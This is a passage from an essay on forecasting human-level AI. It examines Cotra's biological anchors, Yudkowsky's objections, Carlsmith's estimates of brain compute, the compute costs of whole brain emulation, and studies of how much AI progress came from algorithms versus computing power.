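- 2032 with a threefold gain each year

So her decision to slow the measured rate made the forecast date about five years later, and the measurement itself added another seven. The choice of anchor also matters much less at the higher rate. The short horizon becomes affordable in 2028, and even the computation of all animal evolution does so in about 2041. The two requirements differ by almost ten orders of magnitude, but their dates are now only thirteen years apart instead of thirty-four.

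*Takeoff speeds update* (2025) calculates that Davidson's model also started with too low a growth rate for effective compute, about 2.5-fold a year when the true figure was about 12-fold. The model's settings imply that physical computing was growing only 1.9-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data showed four- to fivefold growth. Underestimating hardware growth therefore contributed about as much to the model's error as underestimating algorithmic progress.

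Estimates of growth since 2020 still differ somewhat. Epoch AI's fivefold yearly increase in training compute, combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, would make effective compute grow 15-fold a year. The difference has little effect on dates, since a billionfold increase takes 8.7 years at 10.7-fold yearly growth and 7.7 years at 15-fold.

How long such growth can last matters more. *Takeoff speeds update* predicts that physical computing will grow at its recent pace only until about 2030, when the next data centers would cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars. Energy might become a serious constraint at about 10^29 FLOP for one training run, and chip production and the supply of data at about 10^30. Training Grok 4 took 1/200 of the lower figure. Extending the recent trend far into the 2030s will therefore probably give dates that are too early, unless AI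 itself speeds up the research.

### What the update did with the brain

The update first corrected only the growth rates in Davidson's model, and full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034.

It then replaced the training requirement. Davidson had started from 10^36 FLOP, measured with the algorithms of 2022. The update instead starts from the AI systems of late 2024, which it puts at about 10^27 effective FLOP and guesses could do 2.5% of the work in AI research. In Davidson's model, going from 1% of tasks to all of them takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. If current systems are already slightly past 1%, they need about 200,000 times more:

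10^27 × 200,000 = 2×10^32 FLOP

With both corrections, the model gives a date of late 2028. The update's scenarios, which allow for growth to slow, range from 2026 to 2035 and average about 2030. Its aggressive scenario, in which AI does all tasks by the end of 2026, has not happened.

The 2.5% figure is a weak point. The update supports it with a test in which the best models of late 2024 did about as well as human researchers given four hours, but doing well on a four-hour test is different from doing a fortieth of a research job. The update's range is 1% to 10%. Still, researchers can check a guess about current systems against the next ones, but not how many orders of magnitude separate a brain from a training run until the AI exists.

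Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* multiplies investment, price-performance and algorithmic progress, as Cotra did. But it had already replaced her brain-based estimate of the computing power required with one based on how language models' predictions improve with more training.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had argued that forecasts of human-level AI should not be based on biology at all. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) presents the case as a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters, beginning with Moravec. He argues that brains and computers use their resources so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. Nobody would forecast human-level AI by asking when engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. He thought that counting operations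 was no better, because the number needed depends on the method, which forecasters don't know.

Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report did not make. He treats the anchors as closer to a bound than to a prediction of how people will build transformative AI. If training a brain-sized network by known methods would work, human-level AI should be possible by the time somebody can afford to do it, and a better method would only make it possible sooner. Karnofsky also said he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if there were a sensible way to leave out wasted power.

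That reply defends the choice of unit fairly well. Language models have become more capable as their developers used more operations in training, so operations measure something relevant to ability in a way that watts do not. But this doesn't show that the brain is the right guide to how many operations human-level AI needs.

A 2022 discovery shows the difficulty. Cotra had assumed that the training data a network needs grows more slowly than its size, as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then found that, to get the best model for a given amount of computing, data should grow in proportion to size, at about 20 words or pieces of words per parameter. A network of 10^15 parameters would then need 2×10^16 examples, 200 times as many as in the worked example. Commenters on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* found this odd. The discovery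 let companies train better models for the same money, which should bring human-level AI closer, yet it raised the anchor's estimate of the computing required. One commenter concluded that a much smaller network, trained on more data, might match a person. The bound therefore depends on the assumption that the AI has to be as big as a brain.

Yudkowsky also disputed the idea that computing power and better methods multiply. Cotra's rate implies that methods became about fifty times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. If efficiency and computing power are interchangeable, someone with the methods of 2006 and fifty times the hardware should have been able to reproduce anything AI did in 2021. He challenged Open Philanthropy to explain how the methods of 2006 could play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading professional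 in 2016, though nobody seriously thinks those methods could.

Mark Xu, one of several people Alexander quotes in *Biological Anchors*, replied that any method improves with more computing power only up to a point, and that a new method lets the improvement continue. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an example from chess. Using modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 computer championship with a fiftieth of the computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. But the programs of 1995 could not have reached the standard of 2015 on any reasonable amount of hardware.

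Effective compute is therefore a good approximation over a few years in which people keep improving the same family of methods, but a poor one over several decades. Since 2020 people have mostly been improving one family, as the leading systems have all been large neural networks descended from the transformer. This is probably the main reason the approximation has worked so well. Cotra applied it over thirty years, and Yudkowsky's criticism is much stronger over a period that long.

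### Thirty years, again

Yudkowsky also compared Cotra's median, thirty-two years after her report, to Charles Platt's joke that AI is always thirty years away. Matthew Barnett tested the joke on past forecasts collected by AI Impacts. A straight line through all of them matched the joke poorly. When he left out forecasts for dates after 2100, the match was better and the median forecast was 25 years away, but he admitted that the cutoff was arbitrary. This is weak evidence against any particular forecast, because a forecaster with a good method would sometimes get thirty years too.

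*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) makes a more specific objection to the range of anchors. It notes that nematodes did more than 90% of the computing in the evolution anchor, and these are tiny worms whose nervous systems had no obvious bearing on how humans became intelligent. Alexander had replied that the extremes cancel out, and that removing them barely changes the forecast. The essay compares this to an economist who gives some weight to the return of Christ and some to help from aliens, and then says the two cancel out. The middle of the forecast may be unaffected, but including such extremes gives readers less reason to trust the forecaster.

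Multiplying rough guesses can work if each guess is roughly right. Five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, typically give an answer that is wrong by a factor of four or five. But if one guess has no connection with reality, estimating the other four carefully doesn't help. Cotra's model contained two doubtful numbers, the computing requirement and the algorithmic growth rate. The growth rate turned out to be wrong, but nobody will know whether the requirement was right until someone builds human-level AI.

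So far the evidence has supported the anchors less well than the rest of the report. The lifetime anchor has failed in its simple form, because Grok 4 used 500 times as much computing as it specified and was not human-level AI. The evolution anchor is too high to test. With the corrected growth rates, the short and medium horizons become affordable between 2028 and 2032, which is close to what many forecasters now expect. Alexander treats this as a success for the anchors. It is at least encouraging, but the anchors cover so many orders of magnitude that some were likely to look right.

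Yudkowsky was right in 2021 to expect AI sooner than Cotra's report implied. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he later complained that the report's dates had influenced how Open Philanthropy spent its money. He had expected some new approach to make AI easier to build. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* identifies one such approach, which is to have models use more computing to think before they answer. It estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken a hundred times more than the last. Cotra's product has a real gap here, because it leaves out the computing used to produce answers. But much of the progress since 2020 came from the larger training runs she had predicted and from steady gains in efficiency, neither of which required a new approach.

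Yudkowsky's predictions are also harder to score because he gave so few numbers. According to Alexander, the closest he came to giving a date was a not entirely serious offer of even odds on 2030 to the economist Bryan Caplan. Cotra gave probabilities for particular years and wrote down the reasoning behind each term, so other people could find the wrong term and replace it.

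## How much computing would match the brain, and how many years each estimate adds

Cotra's figure of about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain came from Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith talked to more than thirty experts, mostly neuroscientists, and tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task the human brain can do, given the right software. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is still the usual reference.

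AI Impacts (2015) collected published estimates ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. Carlsmith noticed that the most common kind multiplies the number of synapses by how often neurons fire, and that these estimates differ mainly because they use different values for those two numbers. A flaw in this method would make all of them wrong, so several estimates that agree are not independent pieces of evidence.

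### Counting spikes

Carlsmith gave most weight to his "mechanistic method", which adds up the computing needed to model the signals between brain cells.

A neuron sends brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, it can release chemicals that make the next neuron a little more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith counted these arrivals and allowed some computing for each:

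10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second = 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals a second

10^13 to 10^15 arrivals × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The simplest models give each synapse a strength and add it to the receiving neuron's total whenever a spike arrives, which takes about one operation. The allowance of up to 100 operations covers complications, such as inputs that affect each other.

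The program also has to work out when each neuron fires:

10^11 neurons × 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s each = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The upper figure would be enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the flow of sodium, potassium and other ions across the cell's membrane. Carlsmith expected many computational neuroscientists to think that much detail unnecessary. The two ranges are the same, so adding them hardly changes the estimate.

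The computing needed for learning is more uncertain. Carlsmith thought it would plausibly fit within the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow and a program could update them less often than the spikes. Brains also use chemicals that drift through the tissue, non-neuronal cells called glia, direct electrical connections between cells, and the electric fields around active neurons. Carlsmith didn't deny that these affect what people can do, but he argued that each is slower, less precise, less common or less clearly useful than ordinary spikes, so modeling them would add little to the computing already needed for the spikes.

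The total depends heavily on the firing rate, and Carlsmith's is lower than most. Kurzweil, for example, used 200 calculations a second for each connection. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives typical baseline rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second for recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus, with some neurons averaging 10 to 20 or more during a task. Carlsmith's rate may therefore be a few times too low, which is a small error in a range that covers four orders of magnitude.

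Basing the estimate on spikes could cause a larger error. If a program has to recalculate every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived, it needs at least a thousand times as much computing as one that waits for spikes. But neurons are noisy and many seem to do much the same thing, so modeling each one may be wasteful. Carlsmith also pointed out that modeling the parts of an ordinary computer in the same way would overestimate how much computing it does. He found the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one, though he admitted that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

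The experts disagreed partly because they started from different assumptions. Some started with a simple model that had worked reasonably well and wanted evidence before adding to it, while others started with all the complexity of the cell and wanted evidence before leaving anything out. Neuroscience can't yet provide the evidence either group wanted. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed the difficulty in 2017 by using standard neuroscientific methods to study a simulated 6502 microprocessor, a chip found in early home computers. They could observe and change anything in it, but still couldn't get a meaningful account of how it processed information. If researchers using these methods can miss how a simple chip is organized, their failure to find a use for some process in a neuron is weak evidence that it has none.

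### Scaling up from vision

Carlsmith's functional method avoids this problem by measuring the computing used by an existing program that can roughly do the job of one part of the brain, then scaling up to the whole brain.

Moravec estimated the computing needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina. Carlsmith repeated the calculation using deep networks that researchers had trained to predict when the retina's output cells will fire. On natural images, these networks do better than various other models. Running such a network for all of the retina's output cells, of which there are about a million, would take very roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. The brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure therefore gives 10^12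 to 10^15 for the whole brain, while the deep networks give 10^16 to 10^20.

Carlsmith took the higher range as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 might be too low. Moravec had certainly left out some of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. But a deep network that predicts cells' behavior well may be far larger than it needs to be, as later work on the simulated rat neuron showed. The retina also changes less with experience than most of the brain does.

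The second calculation uses the visual cortex, which processes what the retina sends. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, needs about 10^9 FLOP to sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories. People can recognize about ten images a second, so keeping up with them would take 10^10 FLOP/s. In Carlsmith's middle case, this sort of recognition occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and a program would need 100 times as much computing to do it as well as a person:

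10^10 FLOP/s × 100 ÷ (0.01% to 0.1%) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

Other inputs give estimates from 10^13 to 3×10^17. Carlsmith called his inputs "very made-up". The factor of 100 is particularly doubtful, because networks of that period made mistakes no person would make, and nobody knows how many categories a person can recognize.

The calculation is still useful because it shows what a high estimate requires. An estimate well above 10^17 can be right only if modeling just 1% of the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, would take a thousand times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2. That is possible, because the visual cortex does much more than name objects, but it makes Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 look rather high.

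A third approach, the communication method, compares how quickly brains and computers can move information. AI Impacts used a test in which a computer follows links through a large random network. If each spike that crosses a synapse counts as one link, the brain follows 2×10^13 to 6×10^14 links a second. The supercomputers it looked at performed 500 to 600 FLOP per link, so a brain with the same ratio would perform about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano made a looser comparison with Nvidia's V100 chip and found that it could communicate at least as well as the brain, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith had not checked either figure. Both assume that evolution produced the same balance between communication and arithmetic as computer engineers did, and there is no obvious reason why it should have.

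### What "enough" means

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is less than 10%. Under Landauer's limit, an ideal 20-watt computer doing 8-bit arithmetic could reach about 10^21 FLOP/s, though Carlsmith didn't consider that a strict ceiling. These estimates are one person's judgments about very unsettled science, and Carlsmith suspected that the experts who agreed to talk were more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole.

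He was interested only in what a system can do, not in whether it is conscious or works anything like a brain. His examples were solving a complex software problem within an hour of reading a description of it, reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition in six hours. The estimate assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy.

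People often ask instead how many FLOP/s are "equivalent" to a brain. Carlsmith thought the question too vague to answer. "Equivalent" could mean the least computing that would do the brain's tasks, the amount needed to do them in the brain's way, the amount needed by a system that people could find and build, or a looser analogy with engineered computers.

A forecaster mostly wants to know how much computing a system people could build would need, and an estimate of the brain's computing doesn't tell them that. The first working program may be very inefficient, so the first human-level AI could need more computing than the brain estimate suggests, even if that estimate is right.

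By Carlsmith's best guess, computers in 2020 were already fast enough to match the brain. A V100 chip cost about $10,000 and could perform up to 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them could have reached his estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for about $100,000. Carlsmith warned that this didn't mean human-level AI was close, because somebody still had to create and train the system.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation needs more computing because it has to reproduce how a brain works as well as what it does. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could learn to write like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory itself, or could report that it was missing.

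Emulation is also the route to human-level AI on which hardware might most plausibly set the date, because an engineer who can copy a brain doesn't need to discover the algorithm it uses. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation* that the engineer needs only a detailed scan and the rules by which each small part responds to its neighbors, and doesn't have to understand how the parts produce intelligence.

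This works only if the engineer can ignore detail below some scale. Bits in a computer have this property, since one can copy a program exactly without knowing about the electrons in the chip, but turbulent water does not. Nobody knows where the cut-off is in a brain, or whether it has one. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore listed eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum states. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop in Oxford, most participants favored levels four to six:

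| Level | What the program keeps track of | FLOP/s | Affordable for $1 million, ordinary computers | Affordable for $1 million, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | firing and the state of each synapse | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | the above, plus ion channels, currents and voltages | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolome | the above, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |

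The first figure seems to contain a mistake, which Carlsmith also noticed. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10^15 connections, ten operations for each and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10^19. They didn't think such errors mattered much, because an extra order of magnitude would add only about five years to the date. That is fair for one order of magnitude, but their three levels span seven, and the dates in the table span 25 years on the faster trend and 45 on the slower.

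Actual progress has fallen between their two trends. At the end of 2025, $1 million bought chips with a peak speed of about 1.75×10^17 8-bit operations a second. At the current rate of improvement, the same sum will buy 10^18 operations a second around 2030, eleven years later than the optimistic date and twelve years earlier than the cautious one.

Zanichelli and colleagues re-estimated the computing needed for two kinds of brain model. The simpler one uses neurons that add up their inputs, slowly lose charge and fire when the total reaches a threshold. The other divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion channels, which is probably enough to capture some of the computing done by dendrites. Its synapses also briefly weaken or strengthen after use. Neither model includes the lasting synaptic changes needed to form new memories, so even the second falls well short of a person.

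For a mouse, they put the requirement at 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. If the same figures apply to each of a human's 86 billion neurons, the total is:

86 billion × 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s = 3×10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s

86 billion × 15 to 30 kilobytes = 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes

Memory is the harder requirement to meet. At peak speed, about 340 H100 chips could do all the arithmetic, even at the higher figure. But the chips with the most memory in 2025 held 288 gigabytes each, so storing the brain would take 4,500 to 9,000 of them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates a similar amount of memory, about 2 petabytes, based on 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses. Byrnes thought that 100 gigabytes, one twenty-thousandth as much, might hold everything useful in a brain. The difference is roughly the extra memory needed to copy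 a particular brain instead of storing what it knows in a more convenient form.

Many simulations update every neuron and synapse every tenth of a millisecond. With 170 trillion synapses, that takes at least 1.7×10^18 operations a second, at one operation per update. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive can cut this roughly a hundredfold, but most graphics-chip software for neuroscience doesn't yet work this way. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a simple human model would need about 20,000 graphics chips, compared with 20 for a mouse, and that the chips would spend most of their time moving data around.

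Partly for this reason, actual brain simulations have run slowly. In 2024 a group at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, fewer synapses than a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics chips. Simulating one second took 65 to 119 seconds. An earlier model of the human cerebellum ran 578 times slower than real time on Japan's K computer, which could perform about 1.1×10^16 FLOP/s. If its speed had grown in proportion to the hardware, running in real time would have required about 6×10^18 FLOP/s. That is more than sixty times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range for a whole brain, so the FLOP/s in a model's equations can be a poor guide to how large a computer it needs.

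Neither of these models was an emulation, because nobody had the data to make one. The Fudan group guessed the wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show individual cells. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show its synapses is about one cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the whole. The images took up 1.4 petabytes, and people had checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells when the data came out.

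Sandberg and Bostrom had expected computing power and money for scanning to be the most likely obstacles. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the newer research, names a lack of experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of both hardware and algorithms. The worm *C. elegans* is the clearest example. It has about 300 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. According to Schons, a single chip from the 1980s could have run 2,000 simple model neurons, so the hardware has been ready for about forty years. Yet there is still no complete emulation of the worm, and the best recordings of its brain cover only half its neurons for a few minutes.

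Even for emulation, computing speed gives only the earliest possible date. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away.

### The cost of disagreement in years

The formula Moravec used for the length of the wait also gives the difference between two forecasts that disagree only about the brain:

delay = log10(higher estimate ÷ lower estimate) × years per tenfold increase

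If computing power doubles every eighteen months, as Vinge assumed in 1993, a tenfold increase takes 5.0 years. At 3.6-fold growth a year, John Crox's estimate for the physical computing in the largest training runs, it takes 1.8 years. At 10.7-fold growth a year, which also counts better algorithms, it takes just under a year.

The table starts from Moravec's estimate of 10^14. Its prices are from the end of 2025, cover only the chips, and are based on the chips' peak 8-bit speed.

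| FLOP/s to match the brain | Where the figure comes from | Price of the chips | Delay, doubling every 18 months | Delay at 3.6× a year | Delay at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Moravec | $570 | none | none | none |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's best guess | $5,700 | 5 years | 1.8 years | 1.0 year |
| 10^17 | top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | $570,000 | 15 years | 5.4 years | 2.9 years |
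| 10^21 | Dettmers | $5.7 billion | 35 years | 12.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 10^26 | Hameroff | $570 trillion | 60 years | 21.6 years | 11.7 years |

A disagreement that would have shifted the forecast by 60 years at the 1993 rate shifts it by about 12 at the recent growth rate of effective compute. For anyone who accepts Carlsmith's probabilities, the uncertainty is smaller still, with a better than even chance that replacing Moravec's figure with the true one would delay the forecast by a year or less, and less than a 10% chance that it would do so by more than seven years. At the 1993 rate, the same probabilities would have left the forecast uncertain by several decades.

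But the faster rates apply only to the largest projects, and they are high mainly because companies have been spending more and finding better ways to train AI. The price of computing has not been falling any faster than Vinge assumed. AI chips take 1.7 years to double in price-performance, so for someone with a fixed budget, the gap between 10^14 and 10^26 is about 68 years. Forecasts of when a human-level machine will cost $1,000 therefore still depend heavily on which estimate of the brain they use.

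For emulation, the relevant rate may be slower still. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, over the past two decades peak arithmetic speed has grown 3-fold every two years, memory speed 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. A tenfold increase therefore takes about 4 years for arithmetic, 10 for memory and 14 for connections. If connections are the bottleneck, a model that has to move ten times as much data could arrive 14 years later. The algorithmic efficiency gains in the last column don't help much either, because they come from better ways to train neural networks, and an emulation has to follow the brain's own method.

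The recent growth rates also can't last long enough to reach the estimate in the bottom row. At 3.6-fold growth a year, twelve orders of magnitude take 21.6 years. Price-performance at its present rate would supply a factor of about 5,500 in that time, so larger budgets and longer training runs would have to supply the remaining factor of 180 million. A project that cost $1 billion at the start would eventually cost more than a thousand times the world's yearly output. The delay for 10^17 is more believable, because the same calculation leaves a factor of only a little over 100 for spending and training time. So very high brain estimates would still push the date back by decades, as they did in 1993, unless algorithms made up the difference.

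Another problem is that the growth rates are for the computing used to train a system, while the brain estimates are for the computing needed to run one. In Cotra's model, a system that needs ten times as much computing to run has ten times as many parameters and needs about 6.3 times as much training data, so training it takes about 63 times as much computing. If data has to grow in proportion to the number of parameters, as Hoffmann and colleagues later found, training takes 100 times as much. Each order of magnitude in the brain estimate then adds 1.7 to 1.9 years at the fastest rate instead of one, and the gap between Moravec's and Hameroff's estimates grows from about 12 years to between 21 and 23.

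All these delays assume that AI needs about as much computing as a brain. If a different method can do the same work with less, a higher brain estimate doesn't lengthen the wait. A delay also applies only if the hardware doesn't exist yet, and Colossus 2's peak speed already exceeds every figure in the table except Hameroff's. Someone who accepts one of the lower figures can still expect a long wait for human-level AI, but only because of the cost of training, a shortage of data or the need for an idea nobody has had yet.

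## How much of recent AI progress came from more computing

Forecasters who use effective compute treat better methods as equivalent to extra chips, so they need to know how much the methods have improved. Nobody can observe this directly, because a new language model usually has a better design than an old one and its developers also trained it with far more computing.

To separate the two, researchers start with how well a model predicts text. Its loss is the average, over a long test text, of

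−ln(probability it gave to the word that actually came next)

so a lower loss means better predictions. For any one method, loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows. Researchers call the pattern a scaling law:

loss = E + K × C^(−a)

Here C is the training compute, and E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers find the constants K and a by fitting the curve to models they have trained.

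Suppose a is 0.1, and a model trained by old methods with 10^20 FLOP has an excess loss (the part above E) of 1.0. A newer model, trained with 10^21 FLOP, has an excess loss of 0.63. With the old methods, each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the excess by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79. Two such steps would bring it down to 0.63, so the old methods would need 10^22 FLOP to match the newer model:

10^22 ÷ 10^21 = 10

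Researchers call this ratio algorithmic progress. In the example, effective compute grew 100-fold, with extra computing and better methods each contributing a factor of ten. The growth divides neatly between them because the example assumes that a is the same for both methods.

### The 2024 estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this approach to models from 2012 to 2023. They collected more than 400 models that had been tested on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. For 231 of these, they knew the loss, the date, the number of parameters and the amount of training text. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each word of training text became more effective by a constant percentage every year. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted the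 loss of models left out of the fit.

They found that the computing needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023, they put the total gain from algorithms at about 22,000-fold. (This is a loose figure, since halving every 8.4 months for nine years gives only about 7,400.) Physical computing had grown about a millionfold:

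1,000,000 × 22,000 = 22 billion

On a logarithmic scale, computing accounted for 58% of that growth. A second calculation, based on how much each factor lowered the loss, attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to larger models and more data, and 5% to 40% to algorithms. Both estimates attribute more to scale, although the study is known for finding rapid algorithmic progress.

Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000. No pair of models in their data showed a saving anywhere near that large, and they warned that recent methods might do little for small models. They also couldn't distinguish better training text from better use of the same text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the study's authors, adds a more damaging criticism from the researcher Parker Whitfill. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at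 any given time. If the developers with the most computing also had the best methods, the formula can fail to separate the effects of computing and methods, and the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Some later estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the organization formerly called the Singularity Institute, looked at the models that had reached each level of ability with the least computing. It found that the computing needed for a given level fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. This measures progress in matching existing models, which may be easier than improving on the best one. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

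If AI models became ten times more efficient in their use of computing each year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, would be about a million times more efficient than OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Both are transformers, and the differences in design don't look large enough to explain a factor of a million.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of algorithmic gains by retraining models. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the way the network keeps track of word order and the rule for adjusting its parameters during training. Most of the newer versions reduced the computing needed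 by less than a factor of two.

They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017, which reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it. All the changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements must have overlapped. They then added published estimates for three things they had not tested: networks that use only some of their parameters for each word, better training data, and better ways of splitting text into pieces.

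7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 = about 76

That is 290 times smaller than the 22,000 in the 2024 study.

To see whether the gains grew with computing, the team trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (GPT-3 has 6,000 times as many). It then fitted a separate scaling law to each:

| Design | Fitted value of a |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 |
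| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

Small differences between these exponents have large effects as computing grows. When a modern transformer gets ten times as much computing, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about 24 times as much, to match the improvement. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its computing. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The transformer is therefore scale-dependent, meaning that its advantage grows with the amount of computing used. The components added after 2017 barely changed the exponent, so they save roughly the same proportion of computing at any scale.

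The team identified a second change whose benefit depends on scale, this one in how developers divide computing between a larger network and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any increase in computing into the network. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that network size and training text should grow together. This made little difference to small models but saved more and more computing on larger ones.

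Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training in 2023:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (dividing the computing better) × 2.6 (everything else) = about 3,400

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate, and better data might explain some of the difference. For a model trained with only 10^16 FLOP, algorithmic progress might total a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

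This is a problem for the idea of a yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a company trains the same design of transformer every year, each time with more computing. Researchers who compare its models with LSTMs will measure algorithmic progress of about 63% a year, while those who compare them with a simpler transformer that improves equally fast with scale will measure none. Nobody has invented anything, so what looks like steady progress in algorithms can be growth in computing.

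### How far to trust the small experiments

The team ran its final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips, so the figures for 2023 depend on extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the exponents is wrong by 25%, the total gain could be from 485 to 36,000, even if the curves are right at 10^16 FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers but very little time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

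The direction of the result is more certain than its size. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a separate study that combined a literature review with tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three methods that work at any size together made training 3.5 times as efficient, while published estimates for the transformer at large scale were 10 to 50 times. Another method, multi-query attention, saves memory in large models but did not make training the small one more efficient. Josephson guesses that scale-dependent methods account for about 99% of the historical gain, though his team sorted the methods mainly from the literature and did not test each at several sizes.

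DeepSeek is a good test of the argument because export controls limited its access to the best chips. The final training run for its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Better methods can evidently make up for a large shortage of hardware. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most helpful methods work best in large models, so a group with only a few chips could not have gained as much from them.

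Tom Davidson objected that researchers can often predict from small experiments what will work in a large model, and that progress had not slowed as fewer groups could afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100 chips, probably enough to reveal many gains that depend on scale.

A public contest gives the best evidence that large gains are also possible on a small, fixed amount of hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on the same machine. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. That is more than a twentyfold gain in about two years, as much as Gundlach's team found for a decade of progress at small scale. The contest measures time, so some of the gain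 presumably came from keeping the chips busier rather than from reducing the number of operations. The contestants were improving only one small model for one test. Still, it is hard to believe that they or researchers elsewhere have used up the savings available at that size.

### The part played by better data

Developers have also become much better at choosing training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. One piece of evidence is that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from AI companies. Developers have also moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, and increasingly to text generated by other models.

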